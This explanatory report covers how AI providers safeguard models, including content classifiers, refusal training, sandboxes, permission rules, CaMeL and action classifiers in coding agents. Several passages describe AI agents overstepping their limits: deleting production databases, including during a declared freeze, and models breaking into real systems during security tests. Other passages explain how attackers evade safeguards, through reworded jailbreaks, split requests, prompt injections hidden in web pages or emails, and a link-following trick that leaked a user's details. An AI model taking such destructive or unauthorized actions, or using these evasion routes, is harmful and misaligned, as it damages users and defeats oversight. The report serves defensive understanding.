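# How content classifiers and behavioural constraints safeguard AI models, and how they are tuned

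## What content classifiers and behavioural constraints are

Content classifiers and behavioural constraints are safeguards that AI companies use to limit misuse of their models. A content classifier estimates how likely the text going into and coming out of a model is to be harmful. A behavioural constraint limits what the system can do, regardless of the prompt. Companies usually add refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down some requests. Cybersecurity is a hard case for all of these safeguards because defenders and attackers ask for much the same help.

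### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, and what the model has learned is stored in them. On its own, a model can only write, so any harm depends on what a reader does with the text.

An agent is a language model connected to tools that works on a task over many steps. At each step the model writes a tool call, a structured instruction such as "open this file" or "run this program". Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before it writes the next call. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes such a model as a policy for selecting actions, including requests to other programs and changes to a database. Safety then depends on whether the agent's actions stay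 within set limits, as well as on the wording of its responses.

Suppose a developer maintains a login service, the part of a website that checks usernames and passwords. The developer asks an agent to look for flaws in it and prove that an attacker could exploit one. The agent opens the source files and finds a line that pastes whatever a visitor enters as a username directly into a database command. A visitor could log in without a password by entering part of a command instead of a name. To prove this, the agent writes a short script that logs in this way, runs it and reports that the login succeeded.

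That script is an exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to gain access to a system. The developer now knows that the flaw is real and needs fixing today, but a stranger with the same script and the service's address could use them to break in.

### Where a safeguard can act

A provider can intervene in the model's training, through filters that run alongside the model, or in the system that carries out its tool calls. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) makes the same division: training shapes what a model is likely to produce, filters control what it may emit, and enforcement at execution controls what an agent may do. The paper describes training and filters as only probabilistic and rates execution-time enforcement as stronger. It also proposes a system of that kind, so its ranking deserves some caution, but the division is useful.

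Refusal training changes a model's weights. Developers train the model on requests paired with the refusals they want, or reward it for responses that people or another AI system rate as better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, acknowledges that these methods change how a model responds without removing what it is able to do. A model that declines a direct request may comply when somebody rewords it, splits it into steps or sets it in a different context. Someone who can train the model further may need only a few dozen harmful examples to undo the effect. Refusal training may therefore make refusals very likely, but it can't guarantee them.

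A content classifier is a model, or part of a model, that scores text or a whole exchange for one kind of harm so that the system can block, reroute or log the exchange. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on classifiers. Its classifiers are themselves Claude models, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Some follow written instructions and others are specially trained, and several can run at once, each checking for a different harm.

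Because such a classifier is separate from the model it guards, a provider can change one without retraining the other. The provider can also offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two such versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers covering cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted for a small group of defenders.

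A behavioural constraint is an enforced limit on what an AI system can do, such as a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), a list of permitted actions, or a missing tool. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the defining property is that certain actions are unavailable regardless of what the model concludes. An agent with no means of sending email cannot send one, however persuasive the request. The paper identifies the main difficulty as having to anticipate every class of unsafe action beforehand, which is hard in open-ended work.

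These terms are not used consistently. Many people use "behavioural" for rules that a model learns to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, puts refusal training under "behavioral alignment" and sandboxes under "access control". In this report, a behavioural constraint is always an enforced limit, and learned rules come under refusal training. The categorisation of classifiers also varies. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) groups them with training as "intrinsic" guardrails, although many of them run as separate systems. Documents that appear to disagree about whether a safeguard works may therefore be describing different safeguards.

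### The login request under each safeguard

With refusal training alone, safety depends entirely on how the model responds to the conversation. It might find the flaw, explain how to fix it and decline to write the exploit. It might also ask whether the developer has permission to test the service, but an intruder could type the same reply as the developer.

A classifier checks the same conversation, and more of it than users may expect. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover every request and everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory. Old attack code in the developer's project folder could therefore set off the classifier even if the developer typed nothing unusual.

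According to the same page, users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may scan source code for vulnerabilities. The page lists exploit generation and penetration testing (a simulated attack on a system, normally with the owner's permission) among the requests that may cause a fallback, in which the system sends the request to a less capable model and notifies the user. The classifier would probably allow the first half of the developer's task but flag the second.

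The classifier cannot establish who owns the login service. In a 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges this limit for exploit development and similar tasks. Security professionals do these tasks routinely, and the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Users can claim authorization in a conversation but cannot prove it there, so Anthropic checks identity and credentials separately, through an application process that its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

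Now suppose the developer's company runs the agent in a sandbox that contains a copy of the login service and has no connection to anything else. The agent can run the exploit against the copy but cannot reach the live service or the rest of the internet. Ownership matters much less, because the agent can attack only what the company has put in the sandbox. But the sandbox cannot distinguish an attack from a routine test, and it applies the same limits to both.

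A sandbox also doesn't restrict what the agent writes. If the agent prints an exploit in its final answer, anyone who reads the answer can use the exploit elsewhere. An intruder could even set up a sandbox, put a copy of the victim's software in it and ask the agent for a working exploit. A sandbox under the user's control therefore offers other people little protection from the user, though it does protect the user from the agent's mistakes.

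Each safeguard thus leaves a gap that another can partly cover. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), content guardrails operate between the model and the user, while execution controls operate between the model's proposed actions and the company's real systems. The paper describes the two as complementary. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which deals with agents that do security work, treats classifiers as a best-effort defence that hostile inputs may evade. Its formal guarantee comes from a separate enforcement layer and covers only the effects written into the rules.

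A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier can look alike to a developer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows that software calling the model receives the same stop reason, "refusal", in both cases. Another field, when present, names the classifier responsible, for example "cyber". Resending a blocked request to the same model triggers the classifier again because the offending text is still in the conversation. When several agents share a job, only the blocked agent moves to a weaker model.

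### Scores and errors

A classifier produces a score, which can be thought of as a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood of harm. The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an exchange. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.6, a request to scan the login code might score 0.2 and pass, while a request for the exploit might score 0.8 and be blocked. Comparing the classifier's decision with whether the exchange was actually harmful gives four possible cases.

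| | The classifier flags the exchange | The classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **The exchange is harmful** | Correct flag: an intruder asks for an exploit against somebody else's login service and does not get it | False negative: the intruder gets the exploit |
| **The exchange is harmless** | False positive: the developer asks for an exploit to test the company's own service and does not get it | Correct pass: the developer gets the proof |

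Lowering the threshold blocks more intruders but also more developers, and raising it lets more of both through, so a provider has to decide which error it would rather make. If an intruder and a developer send the same text, both get the same score, so any threshold will either block the developer or let the intruder through.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity inherently dual use, because the capabilities that help a security team find and fix a vulnerability can also help somebody exploit it. A more accurate reading of the text will separate a request to repair code from a request to break into a bank. But distinguishing a defender's request for an exploit from an attacker's identical one takes information from outside the text.

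Dual use also makes errors harder to count. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a case where the classifier fires on out-of-scope content, and the provider's own rules set the scope. If those rules cover all exploit development, blocking the developer's request counts as correct, even though the request was harmless. Readers therefore need to know which definition was used before they can interpret a low false-positive rate.

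Counts of blocks also need careful interpretation. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The company had released Fable 5.2 by November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 60% fewer for cybersecurity. This could mean that the safeguards obstruct fewer developers or that they miss more attackers, so the drop is good news only if the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, as Anthropic states.

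Some false negatives are accidental, but attackers also search for them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker than one that yields a single exploit. Attackers can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so a classifier that rarely misses ordinary harmful requests may still fail against a persistent attacker.

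### Why providers use several layers

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that each of the model's safety mechanisms is imperfect alone, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. This approach is called "defense in depth". Training makes the model more likely to decline dangerous requests, classifiers act during the conversation, and later analysis looks for patterns of misuse that got through. The company's subsequent post on the safeguards adds access controls, which determine who can use what. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that developers in general are adopting the same strategy to limit the damage when an individual safeguard fails.

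If refusal training and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, provided the misses are unrelated. They will often be related, because both safeguards work from the same words, and a disguise that defeats one has a fair chance of defeating the other. A further layer therefore adds most when it relies on something other than those words.

Monitoring across conversations is one such layer. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find activity that looks harmful only when combined. An intruder who splits the login exploit into ten innocent questions, each asked in a separate conversation, might pass the classifier every time but still be detected this way. Detection can also lead to an enforced limit. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic added a way to disable it for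 accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Constraints fail for different reasons than classifiers do, usually because somebody set them up incorrectly. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), the models were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured third-party test environment was still connected to the internet. With those safeguards off, containing the models depended heavily on the isolation of the test environment, which one configuration error removed.

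## Limiting what an AI system is able to do

A behavioural constraint is only as strong as whatever enforces it. An operating system and a person can both deny access to a file, but people get tired. Engineers usually start from the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its current task needs. OpenAI's *Permissions* applies this principle to Codex, the company's coding agent, through named profiles. One profile might let the agent read a project without editing it, while another lets it edit a few chosen folders.

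Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run on a developer's computer, where an ordinary program can read and change almost anything the developer can. The main constraints on such an agent differ in what enforces them and how much they guarantee.

| Constraint | What enforces it | What it guarantees if set up correctly |
|---|---|---|
| File isolation | The operating system | Commands cannot change files outside the permitted folders |
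| Network isolation | The operating system and a relay outside the sandbox | Commands can connect only to permitted hosts |
| Command lists | The agent program, before a command runs | A command that matches a forbidden pattern does not run in that form |
| Narrow or short-lived credentials | The service that accepts the credential, or a relay that holds it | A stolen credential opens only what it covers, for as long as it lasts |
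| Approval | The agent program, which waits for a person | The action does not happen until somebody agrees to it |
| Rate and spending limits | The service that receives the requests or payments | The total stays below a cap |
| Leaving a tool out | The software that carries out tool calls | The agent cannot act through that tool |

### File and network isolation

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are typed instructions to run a program or move a file, for example. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code starts each command inside a restricted process. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which make the operating system reject forbidden operations. The limits also cover any program the command starts, so if a script labelled as a test tries to delete the developer's photographs, the deletion fails.

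By default, these commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but they can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user forbids it. They also cannot write to some files inside the project folder, such as Claude Code's own settings and shell startup scripts. A command that could edit those files could give itself more access the next time they loaded. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* similarly lists the folders that hold a project's version history and Codex's configuration as read-only, even where Codex may edit everything around them.

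A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each requested host (a website or other computer) against a list of allowed names, which starts empty. In Codex, network access is off by default. A user who turns it on gets unrestricted access unless they also turn on a proxy and give it rules.

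File and network isolation depend on each other. An agent may follow malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that, without network isolation, an agent hijacked this way could send out the developer's private keys. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

The same article reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting inside the boundary. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much harm sandboxing prevented.

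It is easy to overestimate what a sandbox covers. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the built-in file reader. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole program inside a container or similar enclosure.

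### Command lists and credentials

A command list classifies commands by their text. OpenAI (2026) has published some of the rules its staff use with Codex. One lets the agent view proposed code changes without asking, and another lets it inspect the company's server clusters. Other rules can block particular dangerous commands or hold them for approval.

Checking a command's text is a weaker safeguard than restricting the running process, because a harmless-looking command can start a script that does something else. According to Claude Code's documentation, permission rules assess a command's wording before it runs, while the sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". A command list therefore helps prevent accidents but is a poor defence against somebody trying to get around it.

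Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a program's right to use a service. An agent often needs them to do its job, but it doesn't necessarily need to see them. Claude Code can replace a token with a placeholder, so that the real token doesn't appear in the command or its logs. A proxy then substitutes the real token when a request goes to an approved host, so a stolen placeholder won't work elsewhere.

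The web version of Claude Code also narrows what a credential can do. The agent holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. Before adding the real token, the proxy checks the request, for example that the agent is sending code only to the agreed branch (a separate line of work on the project). Codex's cloud version instead makes secrets available only while a setup script installs the necessary software, and removes them before the agent starts work. An agent can still misuse whatever access remains, for instance by sending bad code to the agreed branch.

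### Caps and missing tools

A rate limit caps how many times an agent can do something in a given period, and a spending limit caps how much money it can use. If a payment service allows an agent $100 a day, the agent can lose at most $100 a day through that service, even if every decision it makes is wrong. The count must be kept where the agent cannot change it, or the agent could reset it.

Caps work well against harms that grow with volume, such as guessing passwords or sending spam, but they do little about harms that a single request can cause, such as deleting a database.

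Leaving a tool out is simpler still, because a call to a missing tool has no code to run. For example, a user can limit Codex's web search or disable it altogether. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. But removing a tool helps only if the remaining ones cannot do the same job, and general-purpose tools often can. An agent with a shell and an open network connection can fetch a web page without a search tool.

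### Approval before irreversible acts

An agent program can pause and ask a person before taking actions that are too useful to forbid but too risky to leave to the agent. Codex, for example, asks before it edits files outside the project folder or runs a command that needs the network. It also always asks before calling a connected tool labelled destructive, but this works only if the tool's developer has applied the label.

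Human approval matters most when a mistake can't be undone, so it helps to make more actions reversible. OpenAI recommends that developers give Codex a separate branch and save versions often so that they can undo its edits. They then have fewer actions to approve and more time to consider the rest, such as publishing a package or deleting live data.

When permission prompts are frequent, people start to approve them out of habit, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approved were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people can be critical when the question is worth their attention.

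Anthropic also tested this directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

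The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote, a classifier announced in the article that will review actions in place of most prompts. Even so, the fall within sessions is hard to explain by the setting alone, and it is what we would expect from approval fatigue. The 84% reduction in prompts from sandboxing could therefore also improve safety, because a person who sees fewer prompts may read them more carefully.

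Many users avoid permission prompts by writing rules that approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and a further 43% allowed a language interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule allowing one is nearly as broad as a rule allowing any command.

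### How people adjust constraints

Suppose the developer from the login example runs the agent in Claude Code's sandbox, and the tests need a package from an outside website. The connection waits while Claude Code prompts the developer to approve the new host. The developer can allow the host for the current session, save the permission for later sessions, or add the host to the allow-list in advance. In one mode, a command can also carry its own list of hosts, which is the narrowest choice because approval opens them only while that command runs.

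If a program needs to write to one more folder, the developer can allow writes to that folder and keep the program in the sandbox. Exempting the program from the sandbox instead would lift every file and network limit on it. An exemption can be especially risky if the program runs files from the project folder, since the agent could write a file there and then use the program to run it without restrictions.

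These adjustments are more predictable than moving a classifier's threshold, which affects many different requests at once. Adding a host, for example, only allows access to that host. However, these limits need a lot of upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability.

Companies can manage some of this centrally. OpenAI's internal settings allow expected destinations, block others and trigger a prompt for unfamiliar ones. The company uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where the settings need work. Administrators can impose requirements on Codex that users cannot override. In Claude Code, whether users can override an administrator depends on the setting. According to the University of Vermont's guide, users cannot reverse an administrator's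 denial in the permission rules, but they can expand what sandboxed commands may read. Anthropic provides another setting that prevents this.

### How constraints fail

Faulty configuration can remove a constraint without anybody noticing. If a component that Claude Code's sandbox needs is missing, the program runs commands without a sandbox by default, though administrators can make it exit instead. A rule that allows a command can also remove the sandbox unintentionally. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after asking. If the developer has already written a rule that allows the command, that rule also approves the retry, so the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt.

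OpenAI also disclosed a containment failure in July 2026, days before Anthropic disclosed the incidents described earlier. OpenAI's models had got out of a test environment and broken into another company's systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the faulty setup in Anthropic's cases until a review of 141,006 test runs revealed it.

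A correctly configured constraint can still permit a harmful act. Developers often need to reach GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, but a hijacked agent could use it to publish a company's secrets. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the host's name and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it cannot distinguish uploading a bug fix from uploading a customer database to the same site. Blocking only the database upload requires information about where the data came from and who may receive it.

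### Controlling the flow of information with CaMeL

CaMeL is a design for tracking that, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the agent's work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step.

Suppose that a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The process, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, runs as follows:

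1. The privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a short program. The program fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the text to it.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the messages. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
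4. The interpreter stores the address with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the message goes out, a security policy checks that record and allows or denies the call.

An instruction planted in the channel to forward all the messages to a stranger has no effect on the plan, because the program was already written without that step. The planted text could still trick the quarantined model into returning the stranger's address as Bob's, but the policy in step 5 can block anything from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted source.

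The guarantee does not cover which of a program's branches runs. Untrusted data cannot add a new branch, but it can influence whether the program follows an existing one, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder". The plan therefore has to be safe on every branch.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for this kind of attack, has 97 harmless tasks involving simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

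Later tests have found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's score on the banking tasks. These results come from different setups, so they do not show that the original figure was wrong, but they suggest that the loss depends heavily on the model, the adaptation and the policies in force.

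This approach inevitably blocks some legitimate tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a related defence, FIDES, found that many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A rule against acting on untrusted files blocks those tasks even when the file is genuine, because the rule depends on the file's source, and a real bill and a forged one can come from the same source.

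Better models may reduce the remaining loss in task success. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on industrial tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. It requires a model to write a complete program before seeing any data, which is difficult, and stronger models appear to do it better.

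### Later versions and remaining gaps

Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly studied whether CaMeL still works when agents give each other tasks. They built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected each agent separately. An attacker's instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data, but the coordinator included it in its request to the third. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

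Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter stops untrusted data from entering the instruction channel. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, averaged across models. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against the newer GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to their target have worked against every leading model tested.

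Nikolaou and colleagues propose CaMeLoT, a system that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. Ordinary CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of its possible paths and looks for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the model, which can repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

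Tracking information correctly is also difficult. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the secret causes the program to skip that step, the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs about how information can flow. On the banking tasks, it matched CaMeL's score without policy checks, within the margin of error, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

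Agents that operate a computer through its screen present another difficulty, because the screen image is untrusted data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to these agents, but an attack that altered pixels on the screen got past even its strongest checks.

CaMeL and CaMeLoT both assume that the user is trustworthy. They can protect the developer from an instruction hidden in the project's files. But if an intruder asks the agent to write an exploit, the system treats that request as the trusted instruction and plans how to carry it out.

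## Choosing between a classifier and a constraint

Unlike CaMeL, a content classifier offers some protection against malicious users, but it makes mistakes. The choice between a classifier and a constraint also depends on who is making it. The provider runs the model, while the deployer, the company or developer putting it to use, usually controls the tools, credentials and network connections around it.

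| | Content classifier | Behavioural constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **What it works from** | The wording of an exchange, including any files and tool results in it | The attempted operation: which file, host, credential or tool |
| **What it guarantees** | Nothing for a single request; testers can only estimate an error rate | A forbidden operation fails, if the rules and their enforcement are correct |
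| **How it errs** | It misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, and a small change of wording can change the result | A gap or an overly strict rule gives the same wrong result every time |
| **Who can install it** | Mainly the provider, though a deployer can add one | Whoever controls the system where the act takes place |
| **What it costs** | Computing time on every exchange, and lost legitimate requests | Setup, upkeep, and tasks the agent can no longer do |
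| **How an attacker gets past it** | By rewording a request until a version scores below the threshold | By finding a permitted route to the same result |

These differences suggest that a constraint can rule out harm done by acting on a system the deployer controls, but only a safeguard that judges content can stop harm that is in the words themselves. The four cases below test how widely this principle applies.

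### Instructions for a chemical weapon

Suppose somebody asks a chat model how to make a nerve agent. A correct answer is dangerous as soon as the model gives it, because the reader can follow it in a laboratory outside the provider's control. Removing the model's tools would not help, because it can write the answer without them, so the provider has to judge the content.

The nearest published parallel is the biology classifier on Fable 5. Anthropic says it flags both clearly harmful and dual-use content, and that the system sends flagged requests to a less capable model. The classifier also covers a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic blocks these so that fewer harmful requests get through, though this hinders legitimate researchers.

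A constraint can help only marginally in this case. A laboratory could prevent its own agent from ordering chemicals without approval, for example, but that would not affect anyone who already had the instructions and another supplier.

### An agent that could delete a production database

In April 2026, a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task when it deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with its backups. A production database is the live one that a company's customers depend on, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

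In the hosting company Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion of this kind, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted the data at once. Railway later recovered the database and says the customer has all of its data back.

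A classifier would have had little information to judge by. The command named the operation, "volumeDelete", and identified the storage volume by a string of letters and numbers, but it didn't indicate whether the volume held customer records or a disposable test copy. A classifier that blocked every deletion would also block the ones developers want.

Two constraints could have prevented the damage without any such judgment. A token limited to the test environment would have made the command fail, and a 48-hour delay would have given the customer time to reverse it. Railway has since added the delay to its programming interface. The model's provider controlled neither measure, so deployers can't rely on the provider for this kind of protection.

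Telling an agent to be careful also isn't a reliable safeguard. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit, a coding platform, wiped a live database during a declared "code and action freeze". The agent could still delete the data, whatever the freeze involved.

### Exploit development against a third party's network

An intruder who asks for an exploit against another company's login service also plans a harmful act on a computer system, but will run the exploit from a machine that neither the provider nor any honest deployer controls. Only the victim is well placed to install a constraint, by fixing the flaw or restricting access to the service.

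The provider therefore has to decide from the content alone, which doesn't show who has permission. In the login example, it must either block both the intruder and the developer or help both.

Anthropic chose to block exploit development and penetration testing on Fable 5 until the company has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate. This is defensible for a very capable model, but it also prevents defenders from using the model for this work, and they may turn to a less restricted one instead.

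### Hidden instructions in a web page

In the fourth case, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party. A user asks an agent to research a topic, and one of the pages it opens contains hidden instructions to send the user's private information to an outside address.

A classifier that screens incoming text often fails to stop prompt injection, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why. Early attacks were blunt commands, but the effective ones now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people. In one example, an email disguised as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring said the assistant had full authorization to submit an employee's details. The attack worked half the time in testing. Recognising such a message is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context to do it.

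The NCSC, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, makes a similar argument. It calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of these attacks instead of hoping for a complete fix.

A constraint can reduce the impact of a prompt injection attack that aims to steal data, because the theft is not complete until the agent sends something out. Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that this kind of theft requires a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this by limiting outbound requests. Willison notes that text planted by an attacker can still distort the answer the user gets.

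A tool that let Claude open web pages shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an instruction to add the user's secrets to the end of an address failed, however persuasive it was.

However, Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, exploited this. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another page of the same kind, and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the name. The sequence of pages Claude visited revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow such links.

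The constraint failed because its rule had a gap, and the repair removed that route completely. But some useful products need all three parts of the trifecta. An email assistant, for example, has to read private messages, receive mail from strangers and send replies. CaMeL handles this by tracking where data came from. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transmission or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

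### Classifiers that approve actions

Safe Url judges an action. An action classifier does this more generally, deciding whether each tool call an agent proposes may run. A blocked call does not run, as with a constraint, but like any classifier, it can decide wrongly.

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most of the permission prompts described earlier, is the best-documented example. It first applies fixed rules, which allow without a check any file reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder, where the developer can review and undo changes. Shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends broad user rules, such as one allowing any Python code, that would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

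The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds tool results, which keeps instructions hidden in a web page out of the classifier's input. But this leaves the classifier with less context. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

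The check has two stages. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning, and the system blocks the action only if this second review also flags it. The agent then receives the reason for the block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

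In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the quick stage alone and for the full check.

| What Anthropic tested | Type of error | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

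The 17% miss rate is the figure that matters most for ordinary users and the least certain. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

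Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, but few people seem to do so. In one study, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, to attack the classifier with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A gap in a constraint can be fixed without making the constraint miss things it used to block.

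A test by Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, provides very little evidence about what the classifier adds. It tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models.

#### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the action classifiers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, on 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the tasks were deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to clear out old experiment files without saying whose, when the benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete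 only the user's own.

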